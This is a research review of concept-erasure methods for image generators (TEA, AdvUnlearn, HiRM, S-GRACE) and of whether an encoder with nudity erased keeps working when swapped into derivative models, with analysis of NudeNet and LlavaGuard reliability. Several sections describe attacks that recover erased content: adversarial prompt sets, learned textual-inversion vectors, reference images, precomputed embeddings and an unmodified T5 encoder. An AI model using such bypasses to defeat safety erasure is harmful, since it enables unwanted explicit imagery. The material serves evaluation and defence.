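Even perfect erasure leaves the derivative producing nudity for 35% of concept prompts, because the encoder can remove only the extra nudity that comes from asking for it. If the rate was 95% before the swap, a fall to 35% would mean that the erasure had carried over completely. Comparing only the derivative's 35% with the base model's 1% on concept prompts would lead to the wrong conclusion that most of the effect had been lost.

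The bound also applies only to the average over concept prompts, whereas an attacker can choose specific ones. With a limit of 6% for the base model, the encoder could still work perfectly on 95 of every 100 concept prompts and fail completely on the other five, which an attacker would look for. A small $\delta$ on ordinary concept prompts therefore doesn't imply a low attack success rate.

### How close real encoders come

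A distance $\delta$ of 0.05 is very optimistic. The encoder always gives the same prompt the same vectors, and there are only finitely many prompts of a given length. If each concept prompt's vectors differ even slightly from those of every harmless prompt, a classifier could separate the two groups by memorising the vectors. In that case $\delta$ is 1, and the extended bound allows any risk up to 100%.

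Farashah and colleagues prove that TEA's training has an equilibrium at which the two distributions are identical. The proof assumes a discriminator of unlimited capacity and an encoder flexible enough to match the distributions without changing the anchors too much. TEA's actual discriminator is a two-layer network that receives one position's vector at a time, so it could miss information that only appears in a combination of positions.

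The case for carry-over does not depend on exact equality if similar vectors produce similar images. Suppose that moving $z$ by a distance $r$ changes $h_{G'}(z)$ by at most $L\,r$. Pair concept vectors with harmless vectors so that the average distance between partners, $W$, is as small as possible. Each pair then differs in risk by at most $L$ times its distance, and averaging over the pairs gives

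$$R_c(G')\;\le\;R_a(G')+L\,W .$$

$W$ depends on the encoder and $L$ on the denoiser, so the same erased encoder can work well in one model and poorly in another that responds more strongly to small differences. A lightly fine-tuned derivative probably has an $L$ close to that of its base, which is a reason to expect erasure to carry over better to close relatives. A higher guidance scale would tend to increase $L$. This reasoning rests on assumptions, and a guarantee would require measuring $L$ for each derivative.

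### What remains in the vectors after erasure

Two analyses of TEA give some idea of how much of the concept remains in the vectors. Farashah and colleagues hand-marked the words that express nudity in every training prompt, then retrained the encoder with the discriminator applied only to those words. They kept the preservation term and all other settings the same.

| Positions aligned | MMA | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | Average attack success | CLIP score |
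|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept words only | 28.30% | 0.00% | 6.99% | 11.76% | 30.88 |
| All words | 1.20% | 0.00% | 2.21% | 1.14% | 30.65 |

They attribute the result to information mixing across positions. In "a nude woman in a forest", the denoiser can still pick up "nude" from the vectors at "woman" and "forest", even if the vector at "nude" has changed. Some prompts also describe nudity without any single word that an annotator could mark. The effect varies a lot between attacks; for example, both versions blocked every Ring-A-Bell prompt. Aligning fewer positions gave slightly better CLIP scores on ordinary images.

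The other analysis estimates the divergence itself. For each layer of the encoder, Farashah and colleagues averaged the vectors over all positions except padding and trained a linear classifier to separate concept prompts from anchors. From its error rate $\varepsilon$ on prompts held out from training, they computed the proxy $\mathcal{A}$-distance,

$$\text{PAD}=2(1-2\varepsilon),$$

which is 0 for a classifier that does no better than guessing and 2 for one that makes no mistakes. They repeated this over ten random splits of the prompts. This is the measure behind the earlier finding that TEA made the two groups harder to separate, most of all in the last layers, without making them identical.

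Apart from sampling error, $\delta$ is at least half the PAD at the encoder's output. For example, a classifier error rate of 25% gives a PAD of 1, so $\delta$ is at least 0.5. The PAD gives no upper limit, because a linear classifier given only an average over positions may miss differences that a denoiser uses. The depth of the change also matters. Stable Diffusion 1.x uses the encoder's last layer, but a model that uses an earlier layer would receive prompt vectors that TEA had made less alike than those at the last layer.

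However, good erasure doesn't require a low PAD. DES lowered it less than TEA did, yet the two methods were practically tied against attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4. An encoder can also erase a concept by moving the concept's vectors to where they are easy to distinguish from those of harmless prompts but the denoiser doesn't produce the concept. HiRM-R, an extreme case, moves concept prompts towards random vectors that Lee and colleagues multiply by 500. A classifier could presumably recognise these vectors easily. The bound gives no reason to expect such an erasure to carry over, because another denoiser might respond differently to the same unusual vectors, so experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

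### Another denoiser may respond to what is left

The experiments do show large differences between models. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) introduces S-GRACE, another method that trains the text encoder. Attacks on S-GRACE succeeded 12.68% of the time in Stable Diffusion 1.4 but 43.97% of the time after the encoder was swapped into DreamShaper.

Erasure may fail in a derivative because the encoder's output still contains information about the concept that has little effect in the base model. Suppose the erased vectors for a nudity prompt still differ from those for a harmless prompt by some vector $v$. If $W_Kv$ and $W_Vv$ are close to zero in the base model's cross-attention layers, $v$ has almost no effect there. Fine-tuning changes these matrices, so the same $v$ could have a visible effect in a derivative. AdvUnlearn seems especially vulnerable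 because its loss depends on the output of Stable Diffusion 1.4's denoiser and doesn't penalise information that leaves this output unchanged. TEA and HiRM train without a denoiser, which might help them carry over. The published swaps don't settle this, since Zhang and colleagues tested AdvUnlearn on derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.x, while the figures for TEA and HiRM come from FLUX.1-dev.

Such information could remain in the padding after a short prompt. *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that CLIP's text encoder does not mask the prompt from the padding positions, so their vectors also carry information about the words. TEA's discriminator skips these positions, although the changed weights affect them too.

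Models differ in whether they use the padding. *Padding Tone* (2025) tested this by replacing the vectors for the prompt's words with blank padding, then generating images from the prompt's own padding vectors alone. Models trained with a frozen text encoder, such as SDXL and Stable Diffusion 2, ignored the padding, but it carried meaning in models whose developers had trained the encoder. Stable Diffusion 1.4 also has a frozen encoder, which may be why TEA works there without aligning the padding. A derivative that uses the padding might recover part of the concept from it.

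The leftover information has therefore been measured, at least for TEA. It is still a hypothesis that derivatives respond to it more strongly than the base model does, and that this explains the higher attack success rates.

### The derivative may produce the concept unprompted

As in the worked example, a derivative's own tendency towards nudity limits what an encoder swap can achieve. This limit follows from the bound, but how much it matters for real derivatives is unknown. For their swap experiments with DreamShaper and Protogen, Zhang and colleagues report attack success, FID and CLIP score, but not how often either model generates nudity from harmless prompts.

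Their results for the unmodified derivatives show no obvious sign of such a tendency. With the original encoders, attacks succeeded less often in DreamShaper (90.14%) and Protogen (83.10%) than in Stable Diffusion 1.5 (95.74%). But these prompts all aim to produce nudity, so a model could score lower on them and still produce more nudity on prompts that don't ask for it.

The wording of the harmless anchor prompts also affects the limit. Farashah and colleagues suggest that some of the anchors they made by deleting explicit words, such as "a woman taking a bath", remain associated with nudity. A derivative in which that association is stronger would show more nudity for such prompts, and TEA's preservation term would help preserve this behavior because it keeps the anchors' vectors close to the originals.

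### The derivative's denoiser may fit a different encoder

If a derivative's maker trained the text encoder along with the denoiser, the denoiser has adapted to the vectors of the new encoder $\tau'$. An encoder swap replaces them with vectors from $\tau_e$, which is derived from the original CLIP. The denoiser may then render ordinary prompts incorrectly, as well as banned ones. This mismatch could either increase nudity by weakening the erasure or reduce it by making the model follow prompts less closely.

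*Illustrious* (2024), a paper on an illustration model from the SDXL family with retrained text encoders, gives some reason to think that the mismatch can be small. It describes the model's text encoders as interchangeable without major problems, though this remark appears among its recommendations for fine-tuning and does not concern erased encoders. The paper also describes leaving the encoder untrained as the usual practice, and advises against training it without a dataset large enough to prevent the model from forgetting what it knew. The mismatch may therefore affect only a minority of derivatives.

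The same paper also reports that padding in its model, unlike in other models, retains a good deal of knowledge about composition. This agrees with what *Padding Tone* found for trained encoders. An encoder that TEA erased for a frozen-encoder model might therefore leave more of the concept available to a model like Illustrious. No one has tested this by swapping encoders, and encoder mismatch remains a hypothesis for why erasure only partly carries over.

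### The concept may enter by another route

The bound assumes that the prompt reaches the denoiser only through the erased encoder. FLUX.1-dev has two encoders, so its denoiser receives a pair of outputs, $z=(z_{\text{CLIP}},z_{\text{T5}})$. The distance $\delta$ for the pair is at least as large as the distance for either output alone. If T5 is unmodified and separates concept prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly, $\delta$ is close to 1 however well the concept is erased from CLIP.

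Lee and colleagues replaced only CLIP in FLUX.1-dev. With the HiRM-R encoder, NudeNet flagged 37.89% of images from one set of Ring-A-Bell prompts, down from 88.42%. The unchanged T5 is an obvious explanation for the remainder, but they did not test the same encoder with an erased T5. The way CLIP was erased also mattered, since the figure was 57.89% with Diff-QuickFix's encoder and the same T5. Farashah and colleagues replaced both encoders with ones erased by TEA, and 24.51% of attacks still succeeded on average, as measured by NudeNet.

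Images can bypass the text encoder. If a model accepts a reference image, as the FLUX.2 models do, a user can supply a nude picture with a harmless prompt, and an erased text encoder does not change the information in the picture. If software accepts ready-made prompt vectors, a user can also bypass the erased encoder by computing them with the original one. Both bypasses follow from how such models work, but only an experiment could show how often they produce the banned content.

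Added tokens work differently. In textual inversion, a user takes a few images of something and trains a new input vector to represent it, then puts that vector into prompts like a word. The vector still passes through the erased encoder, but it can take any value, which gives an attacker more possibilities to search than existing words do. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect with an attack of this kind, called CCE, on models that AdvUnlearn had erased:

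| Erased concept | UnlearnDiffAtk (existing words) | CCE (learned vector) |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 21.13% | 39.44% |
| Van Gogh's style | 2% | 28% |
| Church | 6% | 36% |
| Parachute | 14% | 48% |
| Tench | 4% | 24% |
| Garbage truck | 8% | 44% |

The learned vector worked better for every concept, and the difference was greatest for objects and styles, where AdvUnlearn had seemed strongest. These attacks ran on Stable Diffusion 1.4 itself, so they show that a learned vector can bring back an erased concept, but not how much this adds in a derivative. Many users already have such vectors, trained with the original CLIP. These would still load into an encoder erased by TEA, which leaves the table of input vectors unchanged, but it is also unknown whether they would still produce the concept.

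## How is the carry-over measured, and how far can the detectors be trusted?

An encoder swap is simple to test because the rest of the model stays the same. Researchers generate images from the same prompts before and after the swap, run a detector over them and compare how many it flags in each set. The result also depends on the prompts, the detector and its settings, so two papers can report very different rates for the same model.

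### The comparison step by step

1. Choose a list of prompts and a random seed for each. The seed fixes the noise from which generation starts.
2. Generate the images with the derivative's own encoder, then again with the erased encoder. Keep the seeds, guidance scale, number of steps and image size the same.
3. Run the same version of a detector on both sets, with the same confidence threshold and list of body parts.
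4. Divide the number of flagged images by the total to get the detection rate for each set.
5. Repeat the whole test on the base model, to have something to compare the derivative with.

Let $r$ and $r_e$ be the base model's detection rates with the original and the erased encoder, and $r'$ and $r'_e$ the derivative's. Then, for the derivative,

$$\text{absolute drop}=r'-r'_e,\qquad \text{relative drop}=\frac{r'-r'_e}{r'},\qquad \text{share kept}=\frac{r'-r'_e}{r-r_e}.$$

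The share kept is the part of the base model's absolute drop that also appears in the derivative. In this invented example, the different measures give quite different impressions:

| Model | Original encoder | Erased encoder | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 90% | 20% | 70 points | 78% |
| Derivative | 60% | 30% | 30 points | 50% |

The derivative's rate fell by 30 percentage points and the base model's by 70, so the derivative kept 43% of the base model's drop. It could not have kept all of it, because its rate started at only 60%. Dividing the relative drops instead gives 64%. Both calculations are reasonable, so a paper should report both models' rates before and after the removal and let readers do either.

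Some prompt sets are small enough for chance to affect the results. The FLUX.1-dev percentages from Farashah and colleagues are consistent with sets of 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts and 121 P4D prompts. A 48% rate measured on 79 images has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Results also vary with the random seed. When Lee and colleagues tested HiRM-R with five seeds on 931 prompts, its detection rate ranged from 2.04% to 3.33%, so a one-point difference between two methods at that level means little.

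### Ordinary prompts and adversarial prompts

I2P, the usual set of ordinary prompts, contains 4,703 prompts written by real users and includes a seed for each. The prompts cover seven categories of inappropriate content in photographic, artistic and illustrative styles. None were designed to defeat an erasure, so a detection rate on I2P estimates how often an erased model produces nudity for people who aren't trying to get around the erasure.

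Attack success rates estimate how often someone trying to make a model produce the removed concept will succeed. Researchers can run the fixed lists of Ring-A-Bell, MMA and P4D prompts unchanged on a base model and all its derivatives. Lee and colleagues use 1,000 MMA prompts and three versions of the Ring-A-Bell list, with prompts of different lengths. They also use 142 prompts for UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack tailored to each model.

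To test a derivative with a tailored attack, researchers can fit the prompts to the erased base model and reuse them on the derivative, which simulates an attacker who shares one list of prompts for many models. They can also fit the prompts to the derivative itself, as an attacker who had downloaded it could do. This should give a higher success rate, so a paper on encoder swaps needs to specify which method was used.

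On I2P, TEA cut the number of body parts that NudeNet detected in Stable Diffusion 1.4's images by more than 99%, to eight, but that doesn't show how TEA would perform against a tailored attack. I2P also leaves little room for improvement in some models. Lee and colleagues report a detection rate of only 4.49% for unmodified FLUX.1-dev on I2P, compared with 87% to 88% on their Ring-A-Bell lists.

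The test should also include harmless prompts, because the rate at which the derivative produces the concept on them limits how far an erased encoder can lower that rate on concept prompts.

### How the settings change the rate

NudeNet gives each exposed body part it finds a confidence score between 0 and 1, and researchers choose the score above which a detection counts. Lee and colleagues use 0.45. Farashah and colleagues use 0.6, except for MMA, where they follow earlier work and use 0.45. Their average attack success rates therefore combine one rate at 0.45 with two at 0.6. An image whose highest score is 0.5 counts as nudity at the 0.45 threshold but not at 0.6.

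Which body parts are counted can matter more than the threshold. NudeNet can report exposed armpits, bellies and feet, which also appear in pictures of people in sportswear. *ScaleErasure* (2026) breaks down NudeNet's detections on I2P by body part for an autoregressive image generator, a different type of model from Stable Diffusion. Armpits and bellies account for 680 of the unmodified model's 1,042 detections. The table below gives the totals with and without armpits, bellies and feet.

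| Body parts counted | Unmodified model | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 1,042 | 296 (72% fewer) | 646 (38% fewer) |
| Without armpits, belly and feet | 331 | 91 (73% fewer) | 358 (8% more) |

Counting six body parts instead of nine hardly affects the result for ESD (the better of two versions), but it reverses the result for UCE, which seems to remove a good deal of nudity when nine are counted and to add a little when six are. With UCE, armpit detections fell from 485 to 104, while detections of exposed female breasts rose from 283 to 303.

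These figures also count detections rather than images, and one image can contain several. *SHIFT* (2026), on another method of controlling image generators, describes its protocol in enough detail to repeat: NudeNet 3.4.2 with its bundled 320n detector, a threshold of 0.6, nine named classes and a count of detections. Without these details, readers can't tell whether two rates measure the same thing.

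Evaluations sometimes differ in both the prompts they use and the body parts they count. Lee and colleagues report that NudeNet flagged 17.80% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's images on the full I2P set, where they counted male and female breasts and genitals. It flagged 24.81% on a subset of 931 prompts, where they also counted buttocks and the anus. Both differences could have contributed to the gap. The choice of prompts and body parts also affects how effective an erasure looks, since Diff-QuickFix achieved a relative drop of 89% on the full set but only 71% on the subset.

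Larger discrepancies remain unexplained. On MMA prompts, with NudeNet's threshold at 0.45, unmodified FLUX.1-dev scores 25.40% in Lee and colleagues and 67.90% in Farashah and colleagues, while unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 67.90% and 93.20%. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 78.17% in Lee and colleagues and 100% in Zhang and colleagues. Since the models are unmodified, the differences must come from the tests. The body parts counted, the version of NudeNet or the image settings could each be responsible. A drop is only meaningful if the rates before and after come from the same test, so one paper's rate can't be subtracted from another's.

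### Two detectors on the same FLUX images

When Farashah and colleagues loaded TEA-erased encoders into FLUX.1-dev, NudeNet still counted 48.10% of the Ring-A-Bell attacks as successful, far more than for the other two prompt sets. They doubted this result, and when they looked at images NudeNet had flagged, they found clothed people. NudeNet had responded to bare skin on the upper chest, midriff and shoulders.

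They then ran a second detector, LlavaGuard, on the same images. NudeNet detects body parts, whereas LlavaGuard is a vision-language model that other researchers fine-tuned to assess images against a safety policy. It rates each image safe or unsafe and assigns it one of nine categories. Farashah and colleagues counted an attack as successful if LlavaGuard rated the image unsafe and assigned it a category covering nudity or sexually explicit content.

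| Prompts | Encoders | NudeNet | LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | original | 67.90% | 11.50% |
| MMA | erased by TEA | 12.20% | 0.30% |
| Ring-A-Bell | original | 72.15% | 46.84% |
| Ring-A-Bell | erased by TEA | 48.10% | 16.46% |
| P4D | original | 58.68% | 20.66% |
| P4D | erased by TEA | 13.22% | 0.83% |

LlavaGuard's rates are lower than NudeNet's in every row, including those for the unmodified model, so lower rates after erasure don't by themselves show that the erasure worked better than NudeNet suggested. The relative drops are better evidence, and they are larger with LlavaGuard on all three sets: 97% instead of 82% on MMA, 65% instead of 33% on Ring-A-Bell, and 96% instead of 77% on P4D. The absolute drop is smaller with LlavaGuard on MMA (11.2 points instead of 55.7) but larger on Ring-A-Bell (30.4 instead of 24.1).

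The check makes it likely that NudeNet overestimated how much nudity remained, but it doesn't establish the true rate. LlavaGuard also makes mistakes, and its classification of a partly dressed person can depend on how strict the policy is. Because it assigns only one category per image, a violent image that also contains nudity might not be counted as nudity. Farashah and colleagues show examples of clothed people among the flagged images, so such errors do occur, but someone would have to label a random sample by hand to find out how often. With either detector, Ring-A-Bell is the hardest of the three sets for TEA on FLUX.1-dev.

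Lee and colleagues also worried about NudeNet's false positives, so they used a general multimodal model, InternVL2.5-8B, as a second judge. They instructed it to describe each image, compare it with a written policy and score its safety from 1 (severe violation) to 5 (no prohibited content). On the Ring-A-Bell prompts, unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 averages 1.18 and HiRM-R averages 4.88, the highest of any method they tested. RECE, which edits the denoiser, ties with HiRM-R for first under NudeNet but ranks third under InternVL2.5-8B, at 4.73.

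The judge's ranking supports the claim that HiRM-R erases nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but its scores can't replace a detection rate. An average of 4 could mean that every image scored 4, or that three quarters scored 5 and one quarter scored 1. The policy covers violence, hate speech and illegal activities as well as nudity. The judge also applies a broad definition of nudity. In one sample response, it gives the lowest score to an image it describes as a nude statue.

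### Why the error rate can change with the model

A detector's sensitivity is the share of nude images it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of other images it flags by mistake. Both rates can differ between a base model's images and a derivative's, even if the detector uses the same threshold and checks for the same body parts.

*Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested NudeNet on three groups of images, counting six body-part categories covering breasts, genitals, buttocks and anus. Precision is the share of flagged images that were nude.

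| Images | Accuracy | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data used to train and test NudeNet | 74.68% | 98.96% | 49.89% |
| LAION, photographs and other images from the web | 75.18% | 98.65% | 51.07% |
| Generated by Stable Diffusion | 78.31% | 99.58% | 56.86% |

The accuracy figures are consistent with equal numbers of nude and other images, which implies a false-positive rate of only about 0.24% on the generated ones. NudeNet missed more than 40% of the nude images in this test. The generated images came from prompts with and without nudity. If some prompts for nudity didn't produce any, and those images were still counted as nude, NudeNet's true sensitivity would be higher than measured.

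On FLUX.1-dev, by contrast, false positives were the evident problem. Both findings can be true because the images differ. Farashah and colleagues suggest that FLUX's higher resolution and more realistic skin make a body-part detector more likely to respond. If so, a photorealistic derivative of Stable Diffusion could also have a higher false-positive rate than its base.

For anime derivatives, missed nudity may be the greater concern, because drawn bodies lack many of the details of photographed ones. *Exploring the Robustness of AI-Driven Tools in Digital Forensics* (2024) found that Magnet AI, a commercial tool for investigators, failed to mark manga pictures as nude although people could easily recognise the nudity. In the same study, NudeNet correctly identified all the test pictures of clothes with bodies painted on them. NudeNet may not share Magnet AI's weakness, so its accuracy on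 anime derivatives needs a separate test.

A detector's published accuracy is a poor substitute for testing it on the images being studied. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) mentions that NudeNet's developers reported 94.7% accuracy on 2,000 images of their own. Liu and colleagues measured 74.68% on images that NudeNet's developers had used for training and testing. The name NudeNet also refers to more than one network. The 94.7% figure is for an image classifier built on ResNet-50, while papers on erasure often use the later body-part detector. Other detectors can do much worse. In the test by Liu and colleagues, Q16, a classifier for harmful images in general, detected only 5.78% of the nude Stable Diffusion images.

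The content of generated images, as well as their style, affects how often a detector is wrong. Suppose NudeNet wrongly flags 20% of images of people in swimwear and 1% of images of people in coats. A derivative that generates more people in swimwear than its base would then have more false positives, even if the styles were the same. Erasure can have this effect too, because it turns nude figures into dressed ones. Some of TEA's anchor prompts describe swimsuits and sportswear, so an encoder that works as intended could still lead to images that NudeNet is prone to misclassify.

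### Correcting a rate for detector errors

If researchers know the detector's error rates, they can estimate the true rate from the observed one. Let $t$ be the true share of nude images, $s$ the detector's sensitivity and $f$ its false-positive rate. The observed rate $o$ includes the nude images that the detector catches and the other images that it wrongly flags:

$$o=s\,t+f\,(1-t).$$

Solving for $t$ gives

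$$t=\frac{o-f}{s-f}.$$

An observed rate of 48%, close to TEA's Ring-A-Bell result on FLUX.1-dev, can correspond to very different true rates:

| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | True rate if the observed rate is 48% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 51% |
| 90% | 30% | 30% |
| 57% | 0.2% | 84% |

The first two rows use invented error rates. The last row uses the rates Liu and colleagues found for Stable Diffusion images, which may not apply to FLUX. NudeNet's 48% could therefore be far too high or far too low, depending on whether false positives outnumber misses.

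False positives do the most damage when nudity is rare. With a detector that has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 4%, FLUX.1-dev's observed rate of 4.49% on I2P would correspond to a true rate of about 0.6%. Most of the apparent nudity would be detector errors, which erasure can't be expected to remove.

Detector errors also distort the drop. If $s$ and $f$ stay the same before and after the swap, then

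$$o_{\text{before}}-o_{\text{after}}=(s-f)\,(t_{\text{before}}-t_{\text{after}}).$$

The observed absolute drop is therefore only $s-f$ times the true one. If the detector misses some nudity but has no false positives, the relative drop is still correct because the sensitivity cancels out. False positives make the relative drop too small because they add flagged images that remain after erasure.

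Suppose erasing nudity from a text encoder lowers the true rate of nude images from 80% to 10% in both a base model and a photorealistic derivative, so the erasure carries over completely. Suppose also that the detector catches 90% of nude images from both models, but its false-positive rate is 2% on the base model and 30% on the derivative.

| Model | Observed before | Observed after | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
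|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 72.4% | 10.8% | 61.6 points | 85% |
| Derivative | 78.0% | 36.0% | 42.0 points | 54% |

The derivative appears to keep only 68% of the base model's drop, although it kept all of it. The erasure can also look more effective than it is if the detector misses more nudity after the swap, for example because the remaining nude figures are smaller or distorted.

To use the formula, researchers need labelled images from each model, before and after the swap. *SHIFT* includes a small human check of this kind for objects, in which two annotators independently judged 120 images per concept without knowing which came from the modified model. The same procedure would work for nudity, but the sample must be large enough. If a detector wrongly flags 10 of 100 clothed images, for example, its false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 16%. With a sensitivity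 of 90%, an observed rate of 48% would then mean a true rate between 43% and 51%.

### Images without people

Even a perfect nudity detector flags nothing in an image without people, so a very low detection rate may mean that the people are missing rather than clothed.

In the celebrity experiments by Farashah and colleagues, an image without a face counted as a successful erasure. They therefore also counted how many of the 250 images for each test contained any face after they erased one, five or ten celebrities.

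| Method | Share of images with a detected face |
|---|---|
| ESD | 66.0% to 73.6% across all tests |
| AdvUnlearn, one celebrity erased | 70.8% |
| AdvUnlearn, five celebrities erased | 82.8% |
| DES, ten celebrities erased | 75.2% |
| TEA | 96.8% or more in all tests |

With a single celebrity erased, about three in ten of AdvUnlearn's images had no detectable face, so part of its apparent success came from not producing a portrait. TEA nearly always produced a face, but not the celebrity's. These figures cover only celebrities, so they don't show how often the methods leave people out of images after erasing nudity.

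The same check is easy to add to a nudity test. A person detector suits it better than a face detector, since a nude figure can face away from the viewer. Researchers would report the share of images that contain a person, before and after the swap, and the share of images with people that show nudity. If the nudity detector flags 12% of the images made with an erased encoder, but only 60% of the images contain a person, the nudity rate among images with people is 20%.

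This matters particularly for derivatives, because a mismatch between the new encoder and a derivative's denoiser could make the derivative follow prompts less closely. FID and CLIP scores might not reveal this problem, because a model can produce normal images for everyday captions but leave people out when given nudity prompts.

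## How much less banned content do existing models produce with an erased encoder?

Loading an erased encoder into an existing model reduced nudity in nearly every published test, but by very different amounts. Successful attacks fell by 83% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of the model the encoder came from, and by only 32% in DreamShaper. In FLUX.1-dev, one encoder reduced nudity on ordinary prompts by two images out of 4,703.

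### AdvUnlearn in Stable Diffusion 1.5, DreamShaper and Protogen

The main evidence on derivatives comes from a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues. They used AdvUnlearn to erase nudity from the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, then loaded that encoder into three other models without further training. They ran UnlearnDiffAtk on each model, first with its own encoder and then with the erased one, and used NudeNet to decide which attacks had worked.

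| Model | Attack success, own encoder | Attack success, erased encoder | 95% interval for the erased encoder | Relative drop | 95% interval for the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (base) | 100% | 21.13% | 15% to 29% | 79% | 71% to 85% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 95.74% | 16.20% | 11% to 23% | 83% | 75% to 88% |
| DreamShaper | 90.14% | 61.27% | 53% to 69% | 32% | 22% to 41% |
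| Protogen | 83.10% | 42.96% | 35% to 51% | 48% | 37% to 58% |

The intervals are not from the paper. They assume 142 prompts, the number Lee and colleagues used for the same attack, because the paper's appendix on the attack doesn't give the number. A total of 142 fits every percentage except 95.74%, which matches 135 out of 141. The intervals for the drop also treat the results before and after the swap as independent.

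In Stable Diffusion 1.5 the erasure carried over completely. Its final rate was five points lower than the base model's, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. DreamShaper kept 37% of the base model's absolute drop and Protogen kept 51%. Chance variation between prompts can't explain why these two did so much worse than Stable Diffusion 1.5. Protogen probably did better than DreamShaper, since their final rates differ by 18 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points.

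The choice of derivatives is a bigger source of uncertainty, which the intervals leave out. This experiment covers only two of the thousands that exist. Even if those two had been picked at random, the relative drop in a third would have a two-in-three chance of falling outside the range from 32% to 48%. The results may not even hold for other releases with the same names. The paper cites version 2.2 of Protogen and a general page for DreamShaper.

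The erasure does little to stop someone trying to get around it in DreamShaper, where prompts succeed 61% of the time. If prompts succeeded independently, an attacker who tried three would get at least one flagged image 94% of the time, compared with 41% in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

The risk from a determined attacker could be higher than the 61% reported for DreamShaper. UnlearnDiffAtk adds five tokens to the start of a prompt and adjusts them over 40 iterations to suit the model under attack. Zhang and colleagues do not specify whether they repeated this for each derivative or reused tokens fitted to Stable Diffusion 1.4. If they reused tokens, 61% is probably an underestimate.

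These figures are not rates for ordinary prompts, which can be much lower. When Lee and colleagues tested HiRM-R on Stable Diffusion 1.4, tailored attacks succeeded 22.54% of the time, while NudeNet flagged only 0.96% of images from the I2P prompts. DreamShaper with AdvUnlearn's encoder might therefore produce little nudity for people who aren't trying to get any, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure this. They also tested the swaps only for nudity, although they had trained AdvUnlearn encoders for an art style and several objects.

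### What the swap costs in image quality

Zhang and colleagues generated 10,000 images from COCO captions with each combination of model and encoder.

| Model | FID, own encoder | FID, erased encoder | CLIP score, own encoder | CLIP score, erased encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (base) | 16.70 | 19.34 | 0.311 | 0.290 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16.86 | 19.27 | 0.311 | 0.289 |
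| DreamShaper | 23.01 | 27.40 | 0.312 | 0.295 |
| Protogen | 20.63 | 24.47 | 0.314 | 0.298 |

They conclude that the swap lowers attack success without a significant loss of utility. The losses are moderate, but they came with less erasure in the derivatives than in the base model. DreamShaper's CLIP score fell by 0.017, about four fifths of the base model's drop of 0.021, but its reduction in attack success was little more than a third of the base model's. Its FID rose by 4.39, compared with 2.64 in the base model. Protogen shows the same pattern: its CLIP score fell by 0.016 and its FID rose by 3.84.

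Some of this loss in quality may come from replacing a derivative's own trained encoder rather than from the erasure. Testing DreamShaper with the original, unerased CLIP would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't do this. The two derivatives already had higher FIDs before the swap, presumably because user fine-tuning moved them away from an ordinary photographic look.

### S-GRACE in DreamShaper

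The 2025 result for S-GRACE is similar. Attacks on S-GRACE succeeded 43.97% of the time in DreamShaper, 3.5 times the rate in the base model. For AdvUnlearn, the ratio was 2.9. The two methods have different training objectives but lost a comparable part of their effect in the same derivative, which suggests that the derivative itself is partly the cause.

Attacks on DreamShaper still succeeded less often with S-GRACE than with AdvUnlearn, though the two figures come from different papers, and their tests may differ. If the attack success rate was about 90% before erasure in both, the relative drop would be about 51% with S-GRACE and 32% with AdvUnlearn. Better erasure in the base model may therefore help in a derivative too, even if much of its effect is lost in the transfer.

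### Does erasure in the encoder guarantee erasure in every model that uses it?

Fuchi and Takagi make the strongest claim about carry-over, writing that once a concept is gone from the text encoder, "we can be sure" it is also gone from any model using that encoder. Part of their argument is that few different encoders are in use and that makers of community models often leave them unchanged.

In one test, Stable Diffusion 1.4 received the text encoder from version 1.5 with "Snoopy" erased. The pictures show that Snoopy disappeared and that the model could still produce the Eiffel Tower. In the other test, DreamShaper received an encoder with "Eiffel Tower" erased, and the tower disappeared from its images.

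In both cases the evidence is a few pictures, with no detection rate, so the failure rate could still be substantial. For example, if none of ten images shows the tower, the model could still produce it in up to 26% of images, at 95% confidence. Fuchi and Takagi also used ordinary prompts, so their pictures don't show whether the erasure withstands attacks.

The Eiffel Tower was also an easy concept to erase. In the experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5, proper nouns such as "Snoopy" and "Eiffel Tower" disappeared early in training, while "banana" remained until the fifth and last epoch. Nudity is harder still to erase, and the maker of a derivative is much more likely to have trained it on pictures of people than on pictures of the Eiffel Tower.

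Their own measurements contradict the word "sure". The erased encoders still let some of the concept through in the original model, so they can't guarantee its absence in others. They erased ten object classes from Stable Diffusion 1.5, one at a time, and generated 100 images for each. An image classifier recognised the erased object in 2.6% of the images on average, down from 85%, but golf balls still appeared in 15% of the images meant to show them and garbage trucks in 8%.

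The DreamShaper result from Zhang and colleagues is a clearer counterexample to the general claim. With the erased encoder in DreamShaper, 61% of attacks still produced nudity. A weaker claim is defensible, which is that putting an erased encoder into a relative of the base model can keep a named object out of a small sample of images made from ordinary prompts.

### A LoRA-tuned model

Lee and colleagues tested erased text encoders in a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 whose U-Net had a LoRA for more attractive images. The LoRA came from SPO, a method that trains a model on preferences between images at each denoising step. HiRM-R or Diff-QuickFix had erased "dog" or "frog" from the encoders. Each prompt was "An image of beautiful" followed by an object.

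They report that both encoders suppressed the erased animal and kept the others. In one example, the original model drew a dog in a park with trees behind it, and with HiRM-R's encoder the trees remained but the dog was gone. As with the Eiffel Tower, the results are pictures. The appendix gives no detection rates, attack success rates or quality scores for the LoRA-tuned model, so its results can't be compared with those for DreamShaper or Protogen.

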